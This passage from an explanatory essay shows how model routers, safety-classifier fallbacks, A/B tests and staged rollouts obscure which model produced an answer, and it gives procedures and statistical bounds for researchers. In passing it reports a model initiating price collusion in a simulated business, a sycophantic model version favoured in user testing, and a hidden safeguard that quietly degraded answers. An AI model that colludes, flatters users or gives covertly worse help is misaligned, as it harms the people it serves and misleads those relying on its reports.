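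The same model name can also refer to different versions in different parts of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that the Chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the version in Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer tasks and for programming. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* reported on November 24, 2026, that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab was rolling out. Results from one tab may not hold in another, even when the model names match.

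### A procedure for routed services

The first step is to bypass the router wherever the service allows it. In ChatGPT, that means selecting a specific model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of "Latest". Business users can turn off the "Higher intelligence" setting. The researcher should also stop before reaching a usage limit, because later answers may come from another model.

Selecting a model does not determine how much it reasons. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking and unintentionally lowered Extended too, which it restored on February 4. Anyone who tested "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" between those dates got less reasoning than the same setting gave before or after.

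The next step is to record every label on the screen, along with the date, plan, tab, selected level and any notice about limits. Missing labels prove little. For example, in the GPT-5.5 period, ChatGPT did not always show a trace of its thinking when Instant passed a request to the Thinking model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In a Business workspace, the reasoning allowance is an indirect clue, because automatic reasoning can use it up while the menu still shows Instant.

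Each prompt then needs many runs, each in a fresh conversation, because earlier turns are part of the router's input and an old chat may have changed models since it began. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing GPT-5.1 chats automatically continued on newer models. ChatGPT's temporary chats help because by default they leave out memory, custom instructions and plugins. Ten runs are often too few. If a router sends a given prompt to the reasoning model 7% of the time, ten runs have only about a 52% chance of including at least one of its answers, and it takes 42 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

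Finally, the researcher should analyze routed and fixed requests separately. Fixed requests show how often each model produces the behavior, and routed requests show how often users of the automatic setting see it. If the routed rate changes while the fixed rates stay steady, the mix of models answering has probably changed. If a model's fixed rate changes too, the cause is at least partly in that model or the conditions around it.

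The fixed runs also show what range to expect, because the routed rate for any single prompt has to fall between the rates of the models the router chooses from. Suppose the fast model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and the reasoning model 30%, but the automatic setting refuses it 45% of the time over several hundred runs. No mixture of those two models can produce that rate, so there must be a third model or different instructions. This check works only prompt by prompt, because a router that matches prompts to models can have an average over a whole test set that falls outside the range of the two models' overall rates.

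None of this is available for a service that offers only an automatic setting, as ChatGPT did for free users in the first days of GPT-5. A researcher can report how such a service behaved but has little basis for claims about any model inside it.

### Why asking the model is weak evidence

A user can ask the model which one it is. In October 2025, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked". This is somewhat useful, because the application can put the name of the model it called into the system prompt. But the model then only repeats that name, and Cai and colleagues found that without it, a model can identify its family at best.

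Routing adds another problem, because the identity question is a new request and may go to a different model. Suppose the router sends the restaurant question to gpt-5-thinking, and the user then asks, "Which model are you?" That question is short and easy, so the router may well send it to gpt-5-main, which could name itself correctly and still mislead the user about the earlier answer. Asking both questions in one message avoids this, but it changes the prompt and so may change the route.

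The reply "GPT-5" doesn't help tell the four GPT-5 models apart, because it is true of all of them. A more specific reply may still be weak evidence. Suppose the reasoning model replies "GPT-5 Thinking" 60% of the time and the fast model wrongly gives the same reply 20% of the time (invented figures). That reply then triples the odds that the reasoning model answered. If the router sends 7% of such requests to the reasoning model, the odds rise from 7:93 to 21:93, a probability of about 18%, so the answer still probably came from the fast model.

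Identity questions are mainly useful for detecting changes. If a service has given the same name in hundreds of identical runs and then starts giving another, something has changed, though it may be only a line in the system prompt.

### The case for routing, and what a label would fix

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) argued that routing would free users from having to pick the "right" model. Few people can tell in advance which questions need a reasoning model. Routing also saves money and time by sending simple questions, such as how to split a restaurant bill, to cheaper and faster models. It also gave more people access to reasoning models, which fewer than 1% of free users had used on a given day before the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users why slower answers can be better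 instead of removing the router.

But a router can provide these benefits without hiding which model it chose. OpenAI could have kept the automatic setting and shown the model's name under each answer. AI companies usually disclose so little that outsiders have to guess whether a router exists at all. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018, and that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4 also used a router.

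An accurate label on every answer would largely solve the composition problem. Researchers could count how many answers came from each model, see the share move from 7% to 24%, and work out how much of a rise in refusals that shift explains. They could also see the switch to a mini model after a usage limit, and they would not need the identity question.

A label naming the model that answered would not show why the router chose it or what the other model would have answered, so comparing models would still require running the same prompts on fixed routes. The label would also need to include the version and settings to show that the company had replaced the snapshot behind it, rewritten the system prompt or cut the thinking time. ChatGPT's menu gives far less detail, listing GPT-6 Sol only as "GPT-6".

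OpenAI has meanwhile been making the transitions smoother. In August 2026 it wrote that when users move from Instant to a higher effort, the model should seem to be taking more time, without the tone or style of a different model. This is pleasant for users, but it removes one of their few clues that a different model or setting from the usual one has answered.

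## Accounting for safety systems that switch models

A service can also switch models when a safety classifier flags a request as risky or sensitive. These switches affect a small share of ordinary conversations, but they distort measurements of expressed values more than routing by difficulty does, because value tests consist largely of the prompts that trigger them, such as messages about suicide or requests for malware.

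Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how uneven the effect is. When its classifiers flag a request, the service can fall back to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). The fallback rates below come from Anthropic's launch announcement and *System Card* (2026), the model benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a review of outside tests.

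| Use or test | Share with a fallback | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | under 5% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index, ten general tests | about 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line coding | 20.9% of trials | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam, long agent tasks | about 35% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Audit with simulated users seeking misuse | over half of transcripts | Anthropic |

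The audit in the last row comes closest to testing values. Anthropic concluded from it that Fable 5 seemed less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8. That finding covers the whole service, including its classifiers, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 itself declines more often. Anthropic can separate the model's behavior from the effect of the classifiers because it ran its main alignment assessment on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the extra safeguards. Most outsiders have access only to Fable 5, so they can't make that comparison.

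Model switching does not affect some tests of a model's values. Andon Labs, which has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, found that Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to initiate price collusion. None of those runs triggered a fallback, so the behavior came from the underlying model.

Checking a model's identity with harmless prompts won't reveal the switching. The value of r in the formula for the chain depends on the prompt, so the requested model may answer every harmless question and almost none of the flagged ones. The researcher would correctly find that the model was unchanged on the harmless prompts, then wrongly assume the same for the sensitive ones.

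### ChatGPT's safety routing

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reece (2025), a blogger who quoted the plan, called it a good change and was sorry it hadn't come earlier.

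Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving their conversations away from the models they had chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by one user, lex-au, claims that telemetry showed a hidden router sending prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder also reported that users had identified a model by that name. Users could not turn the switching off or easily see when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

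Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, answered on September 28 in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

OpenAI had announced the routing almost four weeks earlier, so users who called it secret were partly wrong. But OpenAI had given acute distress as its example and promised to use a reasoning model. The system Turley described covered emotional topics in general and could also use ordinary GPT-5. Even a user who had read the announcement closely would not have expected a sad but unalarming message to GPT-4o to reach another model.

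Switching models between messages makes a long conversation hard to interpret. If GPT-5 answers the seventh message and GPT-4o the eighth, GPT-4o has GPT-5's reply in its context and may well continue in the same cautious tone. GPT-4o wrote the eighth answer, but might not have written it without GPT-5's reply. As with the GPT-5 router, asking afterwards which model is active doesn't establish which model wrote the seventh.

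OpenAI then changed the models that received these messages. On October 3 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes an OpenAI note that GPT-5 Instant now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking. It also reports that the router had begun sending them to Instant. Digitpatrox is a minor site and dates the update to October 5, so the exact sequence is uncertain. OpenAI itself confirmed in October that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to "safer models".

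The effect on a measurement could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4o encourages a delusion in 30% of test conversations, the replacement does so in 5%, and the router sends 80% of the conversations to the replacement. The measured rate for "GPT-4o" drops from 30% to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and a researcher who compared August with October might report that OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o. If the router was active during Kirgis and colleagues' tests, it could also explain part of the gap they found between GPT-4o in ChatGPT and GPT-4o through the API.

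OpenAI later wrote that earlier signs of distress can change what an ordinary-looking request means, and that ChatGPT now considers this context. The order of test prompts within a conversation can therefore affect the result, even for harmless prompts.

### The visible and hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for four subjects. Three of them were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a request fell under one of these, Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice.

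Anthropic treated the fourth subject, help with building frontier AI models, quite differently. It has since replaced the relevant passage of the 319-page system card, but Willison (2026) quoted the original. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective, by methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
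- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a company can apply only to certain requests.

The card did not specify which of these was in use. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

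Some press accounts wrongly describe the safeguard as a switch to another model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also describes it as quietly rerouting requests. The error matters for attribution because an accurate label under each answer would have exposed a quiet reroute, but it would have shown nothing unusual under Anthropic's actual design, in which Fable 5 did write the answer. A fallback changes r in the formula, but the hidden safeguard changed c instead, or p if Anthropic used the extra weights.

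Such interventions can also change behavior they aren't aimed at. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic called "apparent distress" in the model. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase apparent distress, but someone running a value test on one of the prototypes could have concluded that the model was anxious when a safeguard against competitors had caused the behavior.

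Criticism began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected much of it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a cutting-edge model underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated.

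Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. It told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologized. By June 11 it had revised the system card, and flagged requests about frontier AI development now fell back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests did. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which answers to such requests the safeguard weakened in the first days after launch. On June 12 the company suspended all access to Fable 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, so researchers had little time to run comparisons.

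### Whether a safeguard should be hidden

According to Anthropic's system card, the restriction is meant to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, but they don't stop developers who are willing to break them. After the reversal, a spokesperson also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

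These are reasons to restrict the requests, but a visible block would serve them too. The case for hiding the restriction must rest on what a visible block reveals. A user who sees every block learns where the boundary lies and can keep probing it, but may never notice a restriction that returns a plausible but mediocre answer. Anthropic does worry about repeated probing, and in some categories it now charges for blocked requests to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale.

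Several critics accepted Anthropic's aim but objected to the secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with Fable, but made a serious mistake by acting on them without telling the user. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and called the hidden filter the damaging part.

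The fullest reply is Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguard plausibly pushed the service toward giving worse help without saying so, while the training target stayed the same. If a company can do this, outsiders can no longer infer how a model will treat them from what the company trained it to do. The same technique could make an impartial model favor one government, or change its answers for a single political group, and almost nobody outside the company would know. Forethought wants companies to renounce undisclosed interventions of this kind, or to publish "system specs" that cover the whole service as well as the model.

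For attribution, the reply is the stronger argument. In June 2026, a weak answer about training infrastructure could mean that Fable 5 could do no better, that it was choosing to hold back, or that Anthropic was holding it back. Only the second is an expressed value, and nothing in the answer separates it from the others. The system card told users that such interventions existed, but the affected answers weren't marked. The 0.03% figure doesn't make the problem negligible, because it is an average over all traffic and the share would be far higher in a test made up of questions about building frontier models.

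### Labels and settings in the Claude apps

Anthropic's current system is much easier to audit. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, the app shows a notice after a fallback and labels the response with the model that answered. The model picker then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so if one prompt is flagged near the start of a manual test, every later prompt can go to a different model.

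Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The researcher then gets no answer, which is easier to account for than an answer from another model.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results, so the same typed question can cause a fallback in one account but not in another.

Which model takes over depends on the subject, as the Fable page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explain:

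| Selected model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback |

A test of Opus 5.5 that covers both malware and virology could return answers from three models.

### Fields in the API

The API doesn't switch models unless the developer asks for it. By default, a flagged request returns a refusal, and a developer can arrange for one or more other models to retry it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the fields that record what happened:

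| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| stop_reason | "refusal" if no model completed the request |
| stop_details.category | the subject of the refusal, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm"; sometimes empty |
| model | the model that produced the returned message |
| fallback block | the point where one model's output gives way to another's |
| usage.iterations | each model that attempted the request |

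The last field is the one to rely on. After a fallback, the API may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No model refused those turns, so they contain no fallback block, and a researcher who counted only the blocks would attribute them to the wrong model.

The category field matters especially for studies of refusal, because the model's own refusals express its values and a classifier's blocks don't. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that the two can both appear as "refusal", and that the category identifies the classifier. When the category is empty, the researcher has to leave the refusal unclassified.

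Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), normally gives a refused task a score of zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a real failure. In a test where refusing is the right answer, the model instead gets credit for the classifier's refusal. Inspect can be set to stop with an error at a refusal, and it records how many fallbacks occurred in each task.

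### Mixed models in one reply or session

The same prompt can produce a reply from one model or two, depending on whether the developer streams the output (receives it piece by piece). If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed reply, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over.

Agent sessions mix models more thoroughly. An agent working on a long task may hand parts of it to subagents, which each make their own API calls. Bricken and colleagues explain that when one subagent gets a refusal, only that subagent switches from Fable 5 to the fallback model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

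Suppose a session makes 40 calls, one of which falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and ends with a deleted database. Fable 5 handled 97.5% of the calls, but that percentage does little to show which model was responsible. Opus 4.8 may have written the faulty plan in its one call, and Fable 5 may have carried it out. The researcher has to assign each call to a model and then trace the decision through the calls, and should mark the whole session as mixed if that proves impossible.

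The blocking rate can also depend on the harness. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on a biology benchmark, it recorded refusals 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code.

How often a safety system switches models, and which model it switches to, can also change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a classifier update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. A study that compared Fable 5's answers on medical ethics in June and in late August could therefore find a clear shift even if Fable 5 itself had not changed.

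Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* documents a shift in the other direction. After the suspension, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an additional cybersecurity classifier, and the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by roughly 10 points. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from system records, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score for building software fell by only two points, and scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. The unevenness of the drop supports this, since a generally weaker model would probably have declined more evenly across tasks.

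### Bounds for the missing answers

When some test items fall back to another model, the requested model's answers to them are missing, but a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest scores it could have received. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 30% fall back, and the requested model passes 80% of the rest, or 560 items. Its score on the whole test would be 56% if it failed all 300 missing items and 86% if it passed them all.

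In general, with a share f of items missing and a pass rate s on the others:

(1 − f) × s ≤ score on all items ≤ (1 − f) × s + f

Before sampling error, the range is f wide whatever the sample size. With 1,000 items drawn at random from a larger pool, sampling error widens the range to about 53–88%.

If we assume the requested model would do no better on the flagged items than on the others, the range narrows and its upper limit falls to 80%. This assumption is often reasonable for tests of skill but harder to defend for tests of values, since a model may well answer a dangerous question more carefully than an ordinary one.

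Now suppose Opus 4.8 answers the 300 missing items and passes 60% of them. The same run then supports three different scores. Leaving out the missing items gives 80%, counting them as failures gives 56%, and including Opus 4.8's answers gives (560 + 180) / 1,000 = 74%. Each score is correct for its way of counting, but none is the requested model's score on the full test.

Published results differ by even more. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. If both scores describe the same answers, Opus 4.8 supplied the entire difference, so at least 37.6% of the questions fell back to it. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5 on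 the same benchmark, so here the underlying model's score was probably near the top of the range. Outsiders without access to Mythos 5 can't make this comparison on their own tests.

A clear report of the invented example would read: "We requested Fable 5. It answered 700 of 1,000 items and passed 80% of them. Opus 4.8 answered the other 300 and passed 60%. The service's pass rate was 74%. If Fable 5 had answered every item, its pass rate would have been between 56% and 86%." The report would also include the test dates, the harness and the number of fallbacks in each subject, because an overall fallback rate of 30% might mean that every cybersecurity item fell back and nothing else did. If refusals had no fallback, the report should include their number and how they were scored.

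The bounds matter most when a researcher compares two dates. Suppose that after a classifier update only 5% of items fall back, and the requested model passes 78% of the rest. The score falls from 80% to 78% if the researcher leaves out the missing items, but rises from 56% to 74% if they count as failures. The new bounds, 74% to 79%, lie entirely within the old ones, so the researcher can't tell from these data whether the model's performance changed.

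A better comparison uses only the items that the requested model answered itself on both dates. If its pass rate on those items changed by more than chance would explain, the new mix of models can't be the cause. The result applies only to items that the classifiers let through both times, which are likely to be the least sensitive in the test.

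## Allowing for experiments and gradual rollouts

Two people can have the same plan, select the same model, trigger no safety classifier and still get different systems, because the company has put them in different experiment groups. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. The versions may differ in the model (r in the formula for the chain), in the system prompt or harness (c), or only in the color of a button. A staged rollout releases one change to a growing share of users over hours, days or weeks.

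### How an A/B test assigns users

The assignment usually comes from a calculation, not from a stored list. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* describes the method of a testing platform that OpenAI bought in September 2025. Each experiment has its own salt, a string of characters unique to it. The software combines the salt with the user's identifier and passes both through a hash function, which turns any text into a large, random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same text. As Spotify's *Feature Flags* explains, the software then maps that number to a bucket in a fixed range, such as 0 to 999, and the bucket determines the version. For user u in experiment e:

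bucket = hash(salt_e, u) mod 1000

Here "mod 1000" keeps the last three digits. To test a new version on 2% of users, the company gives it to buckets 0 to 19.

Users keep the same assignment when they open a new chat or restart the program because the inputs don't change. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* confirms that returning users keep their version unless the company reconfigures the running experiment. Changing the salt assigns all users again.

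A researcher who sends a prompt 1,000 times from one account therefore gets a precise estimate for only one group. Suppose version A endorses 23% of bad plans and version B endorses 33%. If two users have different versions and each collects 1,000 answers on the same day, they will probably report rates about ten points apart. Each rate is right for the version that user got, and each user can repeat their own result the next morning.

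Separate salts also make a user's group in one experiment independent of their group in another. If a company runs ten tests that each split users in half, two accounts have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all ten. Most of the differences between groups probably don't affect the values a model expresses, but outsiders can't tell which ones do.

### How a staged rollout looks from outside

A staged rollout can use the same calculation with a moving threshold. ConfigCat's *Feature Flag Evaluation* describes software that gives each user a number from 0 to 99. At 10%, users numbered 0 to 9 get the new version, and at 25% those numbered 10 to 24 join them. Each user switches once, but the average over all users climbs in steps. With the same two versions as before, a four-day rollout looks like this:

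| Day | Share with new version | Average endorsement rate | Rate for user number 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | 24.0% | 23% |
| Tuesday | 25% | 25.5% | 23% |
| Wednesday | 50% | 28.0% | 33% |
| Thursday | 100% | 33.0% | 33% |

User 5 sees a jump on Monday, and user 40 sees the same jump on Wednesday. Someone who pools answers from many users sees a drift over four days instead, and might suspect that the company is retraining the model continuously.

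An A/B test usually keeps the share of users on each version steady so that the company can compare the groups, whereas a staged rollout is meant to reach everyone unless something goes wrong. Outsiders can't tell them apart on the first day, because in both cases a minority of users notice new behavior that others can't reproduce, and that behavior spreads or disappears only later.

xAI combined the two. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company ran a "silent rollout" from November 1 to 14, 2025, sending a growing share of traffic on its website, X and its mobile apps to preliminary builds of the new model. Meanwhile it ran blind comparisons on live traffic, in which the new model beat the old one 64.78% of the time. It announced Grok 4.1 on November 17. xAI had trained the model for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, so the change could well affect a study of expressed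 values. A researcher who used the announcement as the dividing line would have counted up to 16 days of mixed behavior as "before".

The announcement also mentions "builds" in the plural, so early and late users may have had different new models. It describes a share of traffic, not of users, so if xAI assigned each request separately, one account could have reached both the old and the new model on the same day.

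### The Claude Code planning test

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the model describes what it intends to do before changing any code. On March 13, 2026, in *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow*, the developer ramoz (2026) complained that his plans had shrunk from explained proposals to terse lists, and that he was in an experiment nobody had told him about.

He later revised the post. Readers reported that an earlier version described decompiling Claude Code (turning the shipped program back into readable code), and that he removed this part because of Anthropic's terms of service. Those technical details would have been his best evidence for how the test worked.

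After an Anthropic engineer replied, ramoz still asserted that the system prompt limited plans to 40 lines, banned a context section and told the model to cut prose first. He also maintained that paying users should get notice and a way to opt out, and that the test had made his work worse, though he gave no measurements of the harm.

The engineer confirmed the core of the complaint, saying that the test had several variants and that ramoz was among a few thousand users given the most aggressive one, which limited plans to 40 lines. The aim was to see whether shorter plans would produce similar results while users hit their usage limits less often. Early results showed little effect on the limits, so the engineer ended the test. This account comes from one employee's public reply, not a company report, and it did not address the reported ban on context sections.

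Claude itself had told ramoz about the 40-line cap, and it was right, because the cap was in its system prompt.

The test changed only a prompt, but a researcher counting how often Claude warns of risks before acting might well have found fewer warnings in 40-line plans and concluded that the model had become less careful. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, which could also explain worse work that month. Even Anthropic can lose track of such changes. Its own experiments helped hide a Claude Code bug from its engineers that spring.

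### Other tests of behavior, and a test of price

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a small A/B test among the usual steps before a model update, after the safety checks. In this test, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An OpenAI employee wrote in February 2026 that A/B tests can change how ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex behave, and that the changelogs leave out some small changes. The employee said that pinned API models don't change this way.

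*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes GitHub's experiments on a small, randomly selected fraction of eligible users of the VS Code editor. One group kept the existing model and client configuration, while another got a candidate model with its own client configuration. Because the model and configuration changed together, even GitHub can't attribute a difference between the groups to the model alone without a further experiment.

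The evidence about Google is weaker. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on what such tests select for, cites people who say they occasionally reached an obviously different model in ChatGPT or Gemini. Google has not confirmed those reports, and a router, a fallback or ordinary variation could give the same impression.

Price tests are a separate matter. In April 2026 Anthropic's public pricing page briefly showed the $20 plan without Claude Code. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, described this as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups that did not affect existing subscribers. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) doubted the figure because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new page. His reasoning was sound, since the chance of three independent visitors all being in a 2% group is eight in a million. Avasare then explained that the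 test covered only the 2%, but the company had mistakenly changed the page for everyone.

That test changed what new customers could buy without requiring any change in Claude's answers. It could affect a values study only indirectly, by changing who signs up and what they ask. The planning test, by contrast, changed the model's output but no public page.

### How much a small test can hide

Take the two versions from before, with endorsement rates of 23% and 33%, and suppose that 2% of users get the second. The average over all users is

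0.98 × 23% + 0.02 × 33% = 23.2%

A ten-point effect has moved the average by 0.2 points. For a shift that small to equal two standard errors, a researcher would need about 350,000 independent answers from before the test and another 350,000 from during it.

Using several accounts helps only a little. If 2% of accounts are randomly assigned to the test group, the chance that five accounts all miss it is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A tester would need 149 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is in the group.

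If one of the five accounts lands in the group, that account gets the full ten-point effect. With 1,000 answers from each version, the difference would be about five standard errors. The researcher could then be almost certain that the account had changed, but would be wrong to conclude that the product had changed for everyone, because 98% of users would have seen no change.

Five accounts are much more likely to reveal an even split. In a 50–50 test, all five land in the same group only about 6% of the time, and a staged rollout is just as easy to detect when it is halfway through. Five matching accounts are therefore decent evidence against a large split but almost no evidence against a small test.

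### A procedure for outside observers

The accounts should have the same plan, country and platform, because companies may restrict a test to certain users. Where possible, the accounts should also belong to different organizations. Statsig notes that a test can assign versions by hashing an organization's identifier instead of a person's. Everyone in the organization then gets the same version, so matching results from ten colleagues count as one observation. Using the same accounts each month makes it possible to see each one switch.

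Every account then gets the same prompts on the same day, with the same model, reasoning level, memory and tool settings. It is better to alternate between accounts, because if account 1 runs in the morning and account 2 in the evening, a difference between groups can't be told apart from a change during the day.

The researcher also needs to record the version of the client, the program on the user's machine, before and after each session. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025. Even when the versions match, the program can still behave differently, because it can fetch feature flags, which are settings the company controls remotely to turn parts of the program on or off.

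Claude Code has published controls for experiments and gradual rollouts. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, setting DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK to 1 makes the program use the defaults in its code instead of fetching feature flags. DISABLE_TELEMETRY does the same and also stops usage reporting, while DISABLE_UPDATES blocks new versions. Sessions through outside providers such as Amazon Bedrock normally don't fetch flags anyway.

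Turning flags off with these settings also disables features such as Remote Control and the advisor tool, so the researcher is studying a version that most people don't use. An experiment on Anthropic's servers could still affect the session. A sensible test is to run the same prompts with flags on and off, from the same account on the same day. If the behavior differs by more than chance would explain, a flag is the likely cause, though it could control an ordinary feature rather than an experiment.

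Anthropic warns that in the first session after an installation, or after an upgrade that adds a feature, the program may not yet have the flags for some features. They arrive during that session and take effect in the next. Someone who tests right after upgrading and again in the next session could find a difference that has nothing to do with the model, so the first session shouldn't count.

With several accounts under observation, the pattern over time narrows down the explanation:

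| What the accounts show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All change on the same day | A full release, or a fast rollout |
| They change on different days and stay changed | A staged rollout |
| One changes and later changes back | A test that ended, or a temporary fault |
| One differs throughout | A long test, or something particular to that account, such as saved memory |

### Good evidence that outsiders cannot see

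The strongest defense of these experiments is that they show cause and effect better than almost anything else a company could do. Comparing users who chose a new model with those who didn't, or April's users with March's, mixes the effect of the model with other differences between the groups. When the company assigns versions at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in results too large for chance is an effect of the version. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, call A/B testing on humans "correct by design", in contrast to tests on simulated users, which are correct only if certain assumptions hold.

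The method still needs care. GitHub's researchers checked that each group had received its intended share of users, since a shortfall can mean that users were assigned incorrectly. They also declined to multiply the results of successive experiments into a total improvement, because the controls, dates and users differed. An outsider has even less justification for adding up changes seen on different accounts in different months.

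The objection to this defense is that outsiders can't use evidence they don't see. Random assignment gave Anthropic a clean comparison, but ramoz saw only an unexplained decline. One developer who discussed his complaint argued that such testing undermines any study of how useful Claude Code is to an organization over time, because anyone can dismiss a bad result by saying the account was in the wrong test group. Another answered that language models' outputs vary anyway, so a competent study would already repeat its runs. But repetition averages out only the randomness of sampling, because all of an account's runs stay in the same test group.

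A company's evidence also covers only what it measured. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like a version that turned out to be sycophantic. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies probably watch mainly whether users stay, which favors models that flatter people or prolong conversations. This claim about companies' priorities is an inference, although OpenAI does list usage patterns among its measures. The essay also concedes that each test applies very little selection pressure, roughly one yes-or-no decision per update.

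If companies attached a group label to each answer, outsiders could use the same randomization to compare refusals or flattery between the groups on the same day. That would be much stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison.

### The dispute over consent

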